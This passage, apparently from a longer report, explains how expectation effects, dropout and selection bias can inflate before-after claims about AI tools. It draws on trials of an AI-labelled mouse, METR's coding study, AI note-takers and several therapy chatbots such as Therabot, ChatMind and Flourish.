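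In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had each of 28 students click back and forth between targets with an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, a mouse with predictive AI, and a mouse with AI that responded to signals from a sensor on the hand. Expected performance rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale for the plain mouse to 5.6 for both AI descriptions. Speed, errors, and ratings of workload and usability did not change significantly, though a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

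The interviews gave a different impression from the questionnaires. Most participants told von Felten and colleagues that they had noticed some support from the AI. They called the predictive version "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements. No participant suspected deception, even when asked directly. A company that collected similar quotations from its customers could easily mistake them for evidence that the product worked.

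Labels may also influence how people judge a real chatbot. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 British adults a choice between two language models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were actually GPT-4o mini. A random half of the participants also saw energy ratings, which favoured the three-star model, and 39% of that half chose it. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, compared with 6.00 among those who chose the five-star model. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, and those who picked the greener one may have been harder to please. Randomly assigning the star ratings would have ruled out that explanation.

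These experiments show that mentioning AI often raises people's expectations, sometimes raises their opinion of how they did, and has little or no effect on how they actually did. Because the experiments used short tasks with nothing at stake, they are a poor guide to how someone feels after weeks of talking to a chatbot about their problems.

### METR's coding trial

People can also misjudge an AI tool that has a real effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of coding assistants in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and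 without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

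The measured figure compares average times with and without AI, adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty. The unadjusted difference was 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Outside experts made less accurate predictions than the developers. Economists predicted that AI would reduce time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Although this finding about unreliable self-reports depends on task times that the developers reported themselves, they reported one task at a time, and Becker and colleagues could check those times against screen recordings. Enthusiasm for AI would also have led the developers to report shorter times for the tasks with AI, which would have hidden a slowdown.

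The developers were reasonably good at judging how long programming takes. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they did each task only once, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the AI's output and waiting. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a task that feels easier may also feel shorter.

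Expectation may even have caused part of the slowdown. When the developers were allowed to use AI, they could still choose not to, so if they had judged its value accurately, they could have avoided many of the cases in which it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI among five factors that probably contributed. Believing that a tool helps can therefore worsen users' logged results while making their self-reports more favorable.

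The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools used by experts who knew their code extremely well, not to current coding agents, which are far more capable. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the tools might greatly speed up work on less familiar projects. METR's later experiment found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. The trial's more lasting result is that skilled people can use a tool for dozens of hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

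*Vibe Coding* also describes a mismatch in larger datasets. Most developers in a 2025 survey felt that AI had boosted their work, while activity logs from the company Faros AI showed a steep rise in code review time. Both can be true if writing code takes less time but reviewing it takes more. In that case, even an accurate report from one user can overstate the benefit to a team. The logs have no randomised control group, so AI may not be responsible for the whole rise.

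### Logged and reported time in AI note-taking

AI note-taking software listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, 2026) followed 79 doctors in Hawaii through a three-month pilot of one such product, Abridge, using surveys and logs from the electronic record system. The logs cover the 45 doctors who used the software for at least 60% of their notes. Their time spent on notes fell from 66.2 to 52.6 minutes a day.

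In the surveys, most doctors reported saving hours a week. Of the 79 doctors, the number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6, and the number who reported three hours or less rose from 36 to 62. The record system also logs work in the evenings and at weekends, which matches this survey question more closely than the 13.6 minutes does. That evening and weekend work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, and the change was not statistically significant.

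The difference in groups probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since all 79 doctors answered the surveys and the heaviest users likely saved more time than the rest. The surveys and the log also define after-hours work differently. The system counts weekday work as after-hours only before 7 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m., so notes finished at 5 p.m., after the last patient, would count in the survey but not in the log.

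The doctors may also have exaggerated their after-hours work before they got the software. At that point, 43 of the 79 reported at least four hours a week, while the logs of the heavy users averaged a little over two. If people overstate a problem when help is on offer and stop once they have it, the survey will show an improvement even if nothing else has changed. The Swedish therapy patients whose scores fell between sign-up and treatment may have done something similar. The surveys in Hawaii were not anonymous, so demand effects are also possible.

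Harvey and colleagues suggest that the software may reduce doctors' mental load, even if it saves less time than doctors think. On a scale from 0 to 20, ratings of the mental demand of writing notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6, and ratings of effort fell from 14.1 to 7.9, though the change in burnout was not significant. This is plausible because correcting a draft could be less tiring than writing from memory, even if it took just as long. But all four effects could influence how much effort doctors report, and the pilot had no control group. The logged time saving also comes from a before-after comparison, but wishful answers can't affect it.

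### A therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot

We can't tell from logs whether a mental health chatbot makes people feel better, so the choice of control group matters more. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a randomised trial that split 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment into three groups. One group had nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small practical steps towards a goal. Another group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third group only answered the questionnaires and got ChatMind after the study, so it was in effect a waitlist.

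| Comparison | Difference in depression score (PHQ-9) | Between-group effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind and questionnaires only | 2.67 points better | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT and questionnaires only | 2.47 points better | 0.44 |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 0.19 points better | 0.03 |

If the waitlist had been the only comparison, ChatMind's makers could have credited the whole 2.67-point difference to its therapeutic method. But at least two other things could have contributed, namely talking to any chatbot about one's problems and knowing that one has received help. A waitlist doesn't control for the effects of knowing this, because people on it have no reason to expect improvement yet. People given ChatGPT had a chatbot to talk to and some reason to expect it to help. If they expected as much help as the ChatMind group did, comparing the two chatbots isolates what ChatMind's design adds, and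 the best estimate of that is close to zero.

The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, which is too wide to show that the two are equally good. Kuta also doesn't report how much benefit each group expected. Dropout was high, and people who liked AI more at the start were more likely to complete the final survey.

ChatGPT is not a sham treatment, so both chatbots may have helped a good deal through ordinary conversation, or both may have produced little more than hopeful answers from participants. Everyone knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Differences from the waitlist were smaller on a second depression scale, on anxiety and on well-being, and none of those were statistically significant. Kuta notes that longer studies would be needed to rule out novelty effects.

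### The placebo response to digital mental health tools

A sham app comes closer than ChatGPT to isolating the effect of expectation. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, a good sham app should match the real one in structure, look and quality, participants should find it credible, and researchers should promise the same benefits from both. Controls this strong are still rare in trials of similar apps for anxiety.

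*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 trials with 5,680 participants in total. Depression scores improved by 0.44 standard deviations in the groups given sham or weakened versions of digital tools. *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025) found an improvement in anxiety of 0.28 standard deviations across 32 trials.

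These are within-group effect sizes, so the 0.44 cannot all be attributed to expectation. The waitlist groups in Tong and colleagues' review improved by 0.23 within eight weeks, which leaves about 0.2 for everything that a sham adds to waiting. This subtraction is rough because the two reviews cover different trials and different kinds of participants. The response also varied widely between trials and was larger among people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder or worse symptoms at the start. Regression to the mean alone could explain the larger response in these people.

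Some of the shams were also imperfect. In 8 of the 30 depression trials, only the investigators or assessors did not know who had the real tool, so participants may have had little faith in the sham. Other shams might have helped a little, such as a version of an insomnia programme that omitted some of the therapy but kept the advice on sleep habits. These flaws push the average in opposite directions.

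Evidence is mixed on whether the type of control group changes the measured benefit. According to National Elf Service's *Apps for depression and anxiety*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 trials of mental health apps found larger effects when the control group got nothing active, as one would expect if belief contributes to the benefit. But in *Effectiveness of Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Depression, Anxiety, Stress, and Well-Being*, a review of programmes for changing habits, effects were about the same whether the control group got a waitlist, usual care or a sham. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed the sham app was a real treatment, yet their depression scores did not change significantly.

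It is hard to build a sham version of a conversational AI, because a chatbot that talks well enough to be believable may also benefit users by keeping them company. Researchers can instead give everyone the same chatbot and randomly vary its description, telling some people that it is a proven treatment and others that it is experimental. Any difference in measured benefit between the groups would come from the description, but the comparison would not show how much the chatbot helps.

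### Whether an expectation effect is a benefit

A company could reply that it doesn't matter to users whether a benefit comes from expectation. Suppose a lonely man feels better for a month because he is convinced that a chatbot is good for him. He would have felt worse without it, so he has benefited, and he is unlikely to care why. A researcher who subtracts the placebo response would be leaving out an improvement that the man values.

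This is a good argument when the product is meant to make people feel better and they do. If doctors find their evenings less exhausting, that is worth something even if the logs show only a few minutes saved. But the company has to show that users' feelings changed and not just their answers. It can't assume this, because the students with the supposed AI mouse expected much more of it but then rated their workload about the same as before.

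A feeling of benefit that depends on belief may also fade if the belief does. In the letter experiment, people rated their expected speed with the AI at 62 on a scale where 50 meant no difference, but after two short sessions they rated it at 55. Even a lasting expectation effect doesn't support a company's claims about its own model or therapeutic method.

The argument has little force when the claim is about speed or skill, because both can be checked, and being pleased with a tool doesn't make a belief about them true. The developers in METR's study thought they were working faster when they were actually slower, and a manager who planned a release around their estimates would have missed the deadline. Similarly, students who feel that a tutoring chatbot has taught them algebra still have to pass the exam without it.

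Whether feeling better is itself a health benefit depends on the condition. A patient with high blood pressure can feel well and still be at risk of a stroke, so their blood pressure has to be measured. Low mood is part of depression, so relief from it is a health benefit whatever produced it. But depression also affects sleep, work and the risk of suicide, and these may not improve when people report a better mood. If they don't, a user who feels somewhat better may put off a treatment that would have helped more.

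## Dropout and self-selection

A before-after study can only use the scores of people who answer the questionnaire at both the start and the end. By the final survey, some people who signed up have never used the product, some have given up on it, and some still use it but ignore the survey. If the missing people have done worse than the rest, the average change will look too good, even if every answer is accurate.

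### Where users disappear

Researchers who study mental health apps distinguish between uptake (the share of people who start using an app), adherence (the share who use it as much as the researchers asked) and attrition (the loss of participants between the first and the last measurement). AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025) reports average rates from a meta-analysis of 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. Uptake was 92.4% and adherence 61.8%. Attrition was 18.6% at the end of the trial and 28.4% at later follow-ups. End-of-trial attrition varied so much between trials that the 95% prediction interval for a new trial runs from 2.4% to 68.3%.

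Ordinary users probably drop out more than this. Only a quarter of the trials reported adherence, and trials with poor adherence may be underrepresented, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025). People who volunteer for a trial also tend to be more motivated. Outside trials, uptake has been as low as 2% in some countries, according to HCPLive (2025). *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) cites older research in which as few as 3% of people still used a popular mental health app after 30 days.

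Figures for newer chatbots depend heavily on who counts as a user. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, 2026) studied the chatbot in Mental, an app marketed mainly to men. The app had 24,792 users during the study period, but the analysis excluded users who lived outside the US, did not pay or had no valid session. That left 5,082 users, of whom 69.4% came back for a second session. People who pay for an app have more reason to return to it, so the rate among all users was probably lower.

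The paper also gives a "session-to-session return rate" of 92.6%, which is higher because it counts sessions instead of people. Someone with 100 sessions contributes 99 returns to this figure, while someone who leaves after one session contributes only one failure to return.

Yuna is a mental health chatbot that employers offer to their staff. *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna* (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) included all 5,549 adults who had started at least one session, and 62% of them never had another.

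| | App trials | Mental | Yuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 92.4% of participants | 93.5% of paying American users | Unknown, since the study includes only people who started |
| Continued | 61.8% did as much as the trial required | 69.4% had a second session | 38% had a second session |
| Answered | 81.4% answered the survey at the end | Users rated 58.3% of sessions | Users rated 24.7% of sessions afterwards |

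People who never start using a product get no benefit from it, so leaving them out exaggerates the benefit per person offered the product, which is what an employer is paying for. It doesn't distort the benefit per user. *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention* describes a workplace trial in which only 34% of the people offered an online programme became active users. If such a programme improved active users' scores by three points and did nothing for anyone else, the average benefit per person offered it would be about one point.

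People who stop using the product or skip the survey are a harder problem, because nobody knows how they are doing.

### How missing answers produce an improvement

Suppose 1,000 people use an app that has no effect. Over ten weeks, half of them happen to improve by 4 points and the other half get worse by 4, so the average change is zero. People who feel better are more willing to fill in the final survey, so 60% of them answer, compared with 30% of those who feel worse. The company receives 300 surveys from people who improved and 150 from people who got worse. The average improvement among those who answered is

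(300 × 4 − 150 × 4) / 450 = 1.33 points.

Two-thirds of them improved, although only half of all users did.

A general formula gives the size of the error. If *a* is each person's chance of answering and *d* is their improvement,

error = covariance of *a* and *d* / average of *a*.

The covariance measures how much the two quantities vary together. In the example, each person's chance of answering is 0.15 above or below the average of 0.45, and their improvement is 4 points above or below the average of zero, always in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and dividing by 0.45 gives 1.33.

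The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger study would have the same error. A low response rate doesn't bias the average if it is unrelated to how people fared. If 45% of each half had answered, the average would have been correct. Raising the response rates to 90% and 60% would reduce the error to 0.8 points, but it would disappear only if both halves responded at the same rate.

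Researchers can't see how people fared after they left, but they can compare the starting scores of those who left and those who stayed. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 51 of the 285 participants were missing from the follow-up after a month. Their starting depression scores averaged 9.57, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed, and their starting anxiety scores averaged 11.22, compared with 7.33. People who dropped out of the workplace trial had also started with more depression, anxiety and stress. In Kuta's trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT, however, starting severity did not significantly predict who answered the final survey.

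When people with worse scores leave, the group average improves even if nobody changes. The 285 participants in the topic-based chatbot trial started with an average depression score of about 7.5. If nobody's score had changed, comparing that average with the final average of those who stayed would still show an improvement of almost half a point. For anxiety, the spurious improvement would be 0.7 points. Comparing people only with their own starting scores avoids this mistake, but it would not fix the example of the 1,000 users, in which both halves could have started with identical scores.

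### What analysts assume about missing scores

The simplest way to handle missing scores is complete-case analysis, which leaves out everyone with a missing score. This gives the right average change for all users only if the people left out changed by the same amount, on average, as those who answered. That would be true if the scores were "missing completely at random", for example because a server fault had deleted some surveys at random.

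Many analyses make a weaker assumption, which statisticians confusingly call "missing at random". It allows the chance of answering to depend on anything the researchers recorded, such as age or starting score. But among people with the same recorded data, that chance must not depend on the missing score. If young people with severe symptoms at the start often skip the last survey, researchers can estimate their scores from those of similar young people who answered. Hull and colleagues imputed missing scores in the Ash pilot, a method that usually relies on this assumption. The assumption is false if people skip the week-10 survey because they feel terrible in week 10 and nothing in their earlier data predicted it.

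The data can't show whether the assumption is true. Suppose the 1,000 users in the example all had the same starting score and the same recorded characteristics. An imputation model would give the 550 who didn't answer an average improvement of 1.33 points, the same as the 450 who did. In fact, 200 of the 550 improved and 350 got worse, for an average decline of 1.09 points. But the company would have received the same 450 surveys if the 550 had improved by 1.33 points, so no statistical test of those surveys can distinguish the two cases.

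Researchers can sometimes show that scores are not missing completely at random. Kuta tested for this and got a p-value of 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that scores were missing completely at random. Other results from the same trial still make that hypothesis doubtful. Each step up in participants' initial attitude towards AI multiplied their odds of answering the final survey by 1.48, and older people were less likely to answer. Even a much higher p-value would not have ruled out that people's final scores affected whether they answered.

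Randomised trials have missing scores too. In Kuta's trial, 39% of the people assigned to ChatMind completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of those assigned to ChatGPT. Comparing only these people would have undone the random assignment, because the 39% who persisted with ChatMind may differ from the 62% who persisted with ChatGPT in ways that affect mood. Kuta therefore relied mainly on an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the tool. This keeps people who skipped sessions in the comparison but can't recover missing answers, and 35% to 40% of each group did not complete the final survey.

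Dropout rates often differ between groups. Across the 169 trials in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, the average rate was 28.0% in the groups given an app and 23.7% in the comparison groups. The meta-analysis covered by AJMC found higher dropout with apps than on waitlists, but no significant difference between apps and active controls. People on a waitlist may be more willing to answer surveys because they still hope to get the app.

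### Worst-case bounds

Evaluators can also make no assumption about the missing people and calculate the full range of results they could have produced. Suppose 450 of 1,000 users answer, and 60% of those, or 270 people, have improved. The true share is 27% if none of the other 550 improved and 82% if all of them did. It must lie within this range, and the range's width always equals the share of people who are missing, here 55 percentage points.

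The bounds depend strongly on the response rate. This table assumes that 60% of those who answer have improved.

| Share who answer | A case with about this response rate | Lowest possible share who improved | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | End of an average app trial | 49% | 68% |
| 45% | The example above | 27% | 82% |
| 25% | Ratings after Yuna sessions | 15% | 90% |
| 5% | The survey of former British Ash users | 3% | 98% |

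Bounds this wide may not be useful, and it is reasonable to doubt that every missing user failed to improve, but neither point justifies assuming that the missing users did as well as the others. A simple sensitivity analysis is more informative. It calculates how different the missing users would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, most users improved if more than 230 of the 550 missing users did, or about 42%. Readers can then judge whether the rate could plausibly fall from 60% among people who answered to 42% among people who didn't. *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (National Research Council, 2010) has a chapter on the importance of such analyses.

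The same reasoning applies to Yuna. Users rate their mood and stress on sliders before and after each conversation, but only the first rating is compulsory. McAlister and colleagues found within-group effect sizes of 0.55 for mood and 0.56 for stress in the 3,931 sessions, by 1,570 users, that had both ratings. The other 75.3% of sessions lacked the second rating. A session officially ends when the user selects "finish", so someone who closes the app in frustration may never see the second set of sliders.

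On a scale from 0 to 1, mood improved by about 0.09 in the rated sessions. If mood got worse in the unrated sessions by an average of about 0.03, roughly a third of the distance between two tick marks on the slider, the average change across all sessions would be zero. McAlister and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at first sessions, and when they looked only at people with at least two sessions. These checks suggest that the heaviest users weren't responsible for the result, but both leave out every session without a second rating.

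A company can narrow the bounds by contacting a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose it phones 100 of the 550, reaches 90, and finds that 36 of them have improved. Between 36% and 46% of the 100 must then have improved, depending on the ten it couldn't reach. Applying that range to all 550 and adding the 270 who improved among the original respondents puts the share for all users between about 47% and 52%, plus some sampling error. Reaching those 90 people would reduce the uncertainty far more than collecting thousands more surveys at the old response rate.

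### Why heavier users improve more

Companies often report that the people who used a product most also improved most. This pattern can appear even if the product does nothing, so it doesn't by itself show that using the product more causes more improvement.

In the example of the useless app, suppose 60% of the people who feel better keep using it, compared with 30% of those who feel worse. The 450 who continue have improved by an average of 1.33 points, and the 550 who stop have got worse by an average of 1.09. Heavier users therefore seem to do 2.4 points better than lighter users. People who feel better may have more energy for the app, or may credit it with their improvement, while people who think it hasn't helped stop using it. A third factor, such as a supportive partner or a well-organised life, could also make people use an app regularly and recover faster.

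Linardon and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of how use relates to outcomes in trials of apps for depression and anxiety. In the 13 studies with enough data, the pooled correlation between use and improvement was 0.16. It fell to 0.11 when they added seven studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the correlation, which they assumed to be zero. Even the higher estimate means differences in use account for less than 3% of the variation in improvement. The studies measured use in more than 40 ways, which gave researchers many chances to find a relationship, but only 9 of 42 tests for depression were significant.

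The trials behind these data randomised who got an app, but participants chose how much to use it, so the correlation is less trustworthy than it looks. Linardon and colleagues acknowledge that people who benefit more may use an app more, and they call for trials that randomly assign different amounts of use. Few of the apps they reviewed had a chatbot, so the correlation could be different for conversational AI.

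The Yuna study has the same problem within single conversations. Longer sessions were associated with larger improvements in mood and stress, but people are likely to cut short a conversation that isn't helping. McAlister and colleagues also found that sessions with more therapeutic techniques had slightly smaller improvements, and suggest that a few focused techniques may work better than many. But Yuna's software chooses techniques based on what the user says, so people with harder problems may get more techniques.

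Among users with more than one session, mood at the start of a session improved by 0.0002 per session on a scale from 0 to 1, a rate that would add up to 0.02 over 100 sessions. The trend is tiny, but it is statistically significant because it draws on 13,877 sessions. The analysis leaves out two-thirds of the users, and McAlister and colleagues write that the trend "is precisely what survivorship bias would produce". Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by those who remain in it.

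A satisfied user may also be more likely to return. In the Mental app, each additional star a user gave a session multiplied the odds of another session by 1.35, though McAlister treats this as exploratory. If later surveys reach mostly people who came back, they will over-represent those who liked the app from the start.

Heavier use can also go with less improvement. Someone who recovers may delete an app because they no longer need it, while someone who is getting worse may open it every night. McAlister notes that frequent return to Mental could partly reflect over-reliance. An app that helps people could therefore have heavy users who do worse than its light users, and a lack of correlation between use and improvement wouldn't show that the app had failed.

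### When selection hides a benefit

Selection can also hide a product's benefits. If the response rates in the example were reversed, because people who felt better had lost interest in the survey, the company would find an average decline of 1.33 points. The effect can be similar if the people with the most severe symptoms drop out, because their scores would have improved the most through regression to the mean.

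METR encountered this problem when it tried to repeat its trial of AI coding assistants with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. As before, developers submitted their own tasks for random assignment.

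| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean that AI saved time. Both later estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said in surveys that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI for half their tasks.

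Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take the same time by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, the saving on the remaining eight is only 12.5%. If they withhold all four, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment still ensures a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks no longer represent their work as a whole.

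After the random assignment, developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on tasks that were slow to do by hand, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Time records were also less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

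METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. That depends on developers having enough idea of which tasks AI speeds up to withhold tasks where it would save more time than on those they submitted. They could do this even though they had badly misjudged the average effect in the first trial. METR adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls the experiment very weak evidence of how much more.

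METR's more recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned each of them to one of two AI models. No one had to work without AI, and no one could withhold a task, but comparing two models can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

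## Before-after results checked against controlled trials

In every controlled trial, the improvement among people given the tool is what a before-after study of them would have reported. The control group shows how much of that improvement would have happened without the tool. Researchers have run enough trials to make this check for therapy chatbots and for AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes.

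### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College made Therabot, a therapy chatbot, by training a language model on therapy dialogues. They tested it with 210 American adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

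The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the Therabot trial, reports that depression scores (PHQ-9) fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waitlist group in the first four weeks. By week eight, the falls had reached 7.93 and 4.22 points. Therabot's benefit over waiting was therefore 3.50 points at week four and 3.71 at week eight. A before-after study of the Therabot group alone would have overstated this benefit by a factor of about 1.8 at week four and 2.1 at week eight.

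The benefit hardly grew in the second month. Users improved by another 1.80 points after the prompts stopped, but people on the waitlist improved by another 1.59 points in the same weeks, and the 0.21-point difference could easily be chance. Without the waitlist group, the users' improvement would have suggested that the chatbot keeps working without reminders.

The trial's best-known result, reported in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), is that people with depression had "a 51% average reduction in symptoms". This before-after figure doesn't subtract the improvement among people on the waitlist. If a fall of 7.93 points is 51%, users started at about 15.5. People on the waitlist probably started at about the same level, since people were randomly assigned to groups, so their symptoms fell by about 27%. Therabot therefore accounted for about 24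 percentage points of the users' reduction. The 51% correctly describes how users fared, but readers will naturally take it as the chatbot's effect.

The Mental Elf also notes that a fall of five points or more on the PHQ-9 counts as clinically meaningful. The average user improved by at least that much, but the average difference between the groups was only 3.5 points. The benefit could still matter, because the five-point threshold describes change in one person, and an average difference of 3.5 points could mean that some people gained a great deal and others nothing. But a company can't use the threshold to show that its product caused a meaningful improvement, since some people on the waitlist will have improved that much too.

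Therabot's benefits remained when its users were compared with a control group. The between-group effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at week four and 0.79 at week eight, and for worries about weight it was 0.82 and 0.63. Only seven people withdrew, so dropout can't explain much of the difference. But staff supervised the chatbot during the trial. They read its replies after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. An unsupervised version might help users less or cause more harm.

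### How a waitlist can mislead

Unlike people who have never heard of the app, people on a waitlist expect to get treatment in eight weeks, so they may put off looking for another one or feel let down because others got it first. If so, they do worse than they would have done outside the trial, which makes the chatbot look better than it is. The trial can also understate the chatbot's benefit if people on the waitlist take up a rival chatbot while they wait. About 27% of the Therabot participants were already in some other treatment. Random assignment should have spread them evenly between the groups at the start, but participants could still change their treatment later.

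A waitlist also doesn't control for expectation. The researchers tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact, but daily prompts from a responsive chatbot are hard to match. In Kuta's trial, ChatMind's advantage over a waitlist almost disappeared when it was compared with ordinary ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether Therabot's 3.71 points would shrink as much. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary of the trial by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, recommends that future research include an active control and a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

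The trial had no therapy group, so Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, relies on results from other studies when he compares its results to those of people in good outpatient therapy. Similar before-after improvements don't show that two treatments help equally.

### Other chatbot trials

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie, with 486 students at three American colleges over six weeks of the autumn term. Half the students, chosen at random, were given the app and asked to use it at least twice a week. The others went without it until the study ended.

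Loneliness fell in both groups, as one might expect when students are settling in and making friends. On a scale from 3 to 9, the average fell from 5.58 to 5.10 among students with the app and from 5.60 to 5.40 among those without it. At week six, the control group had therefore improved 42% as much as the app group. At week four the figure had been 73%, because the control group's loneliness dropped early in the term and then rose again. The size of the error in a before-after study can therefore depend on when the researchers stop measuring.

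Mindfulness fell slightly among Flourish users but much more in the control group, perhaps because midterms and deadlines were wearing students down. A before-after study would have missed this benefit and suggested that the app had no effect on mindfulness or slightly reduced it.

| Trial and outcome | Design | Change among users | Change among controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, depression at week 4 (0–27) | Randomised, waitlist | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 points better |
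| Therabot, depression at week 8 (0–27) | Randomised, waitlist | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 points better |
| Flourish, loneliness at week 6 (3–9) | Randomised, waitlist | −0.48 | −0.20 | 0.28 points better |
| Flourish, mindfulness at week 6 (0–30, high is good) | Randomised, waitlist | −0.24 | −1.74 | 1.50 points better |

The evidence for Flourish is weaker than the list of benefits suggests. Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, and most of the significant ones had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so one or two may be due to chance. Depression, anxiety and stress did not improve significantly more with the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it, and a third holds shares. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that a waitlist can't rule out effects of feeling supported or wanting to please. They reply that 58% of users, when asked what using the app was like,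 mentioned better well-being unprompted. Those comments don't rule out these effects either, since most of the students with the supposed AI mouse also described help they hadn't received.

In some trials, the before-after change was almost the same with and without the assistant. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients in London waiting for talking therapy. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. The trial randomised only 76 people and lost 30 of them, so it could have missed a real benefit. A before-after study of the Wysa group alone would have had even fewer people, but it might still have reported the 2.62-point change as promising.

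*Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety disorder with a waitlist. For general anxiety, both therapies had much larger effect sizes within groups than compared with the waitlist. The psychodynamic version, which deals with inner conflicts and past relationships, had a within-group effect size of 0.71, but its effect size compared with the waitlist was 0.12 and not statistically significant. For the cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) version, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, the figures were 0.43 and 0.06. General anxiety was a secondary outcome, so these figures don't show whether the therapies helped with social anxiety itself.

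Other benefits have held up in larger trials. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied 1,964 distressed Mexican women and gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI-powered app. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations compared with no access. Women with the app also slept better and missed less work, and the trial found no evidence of harm.

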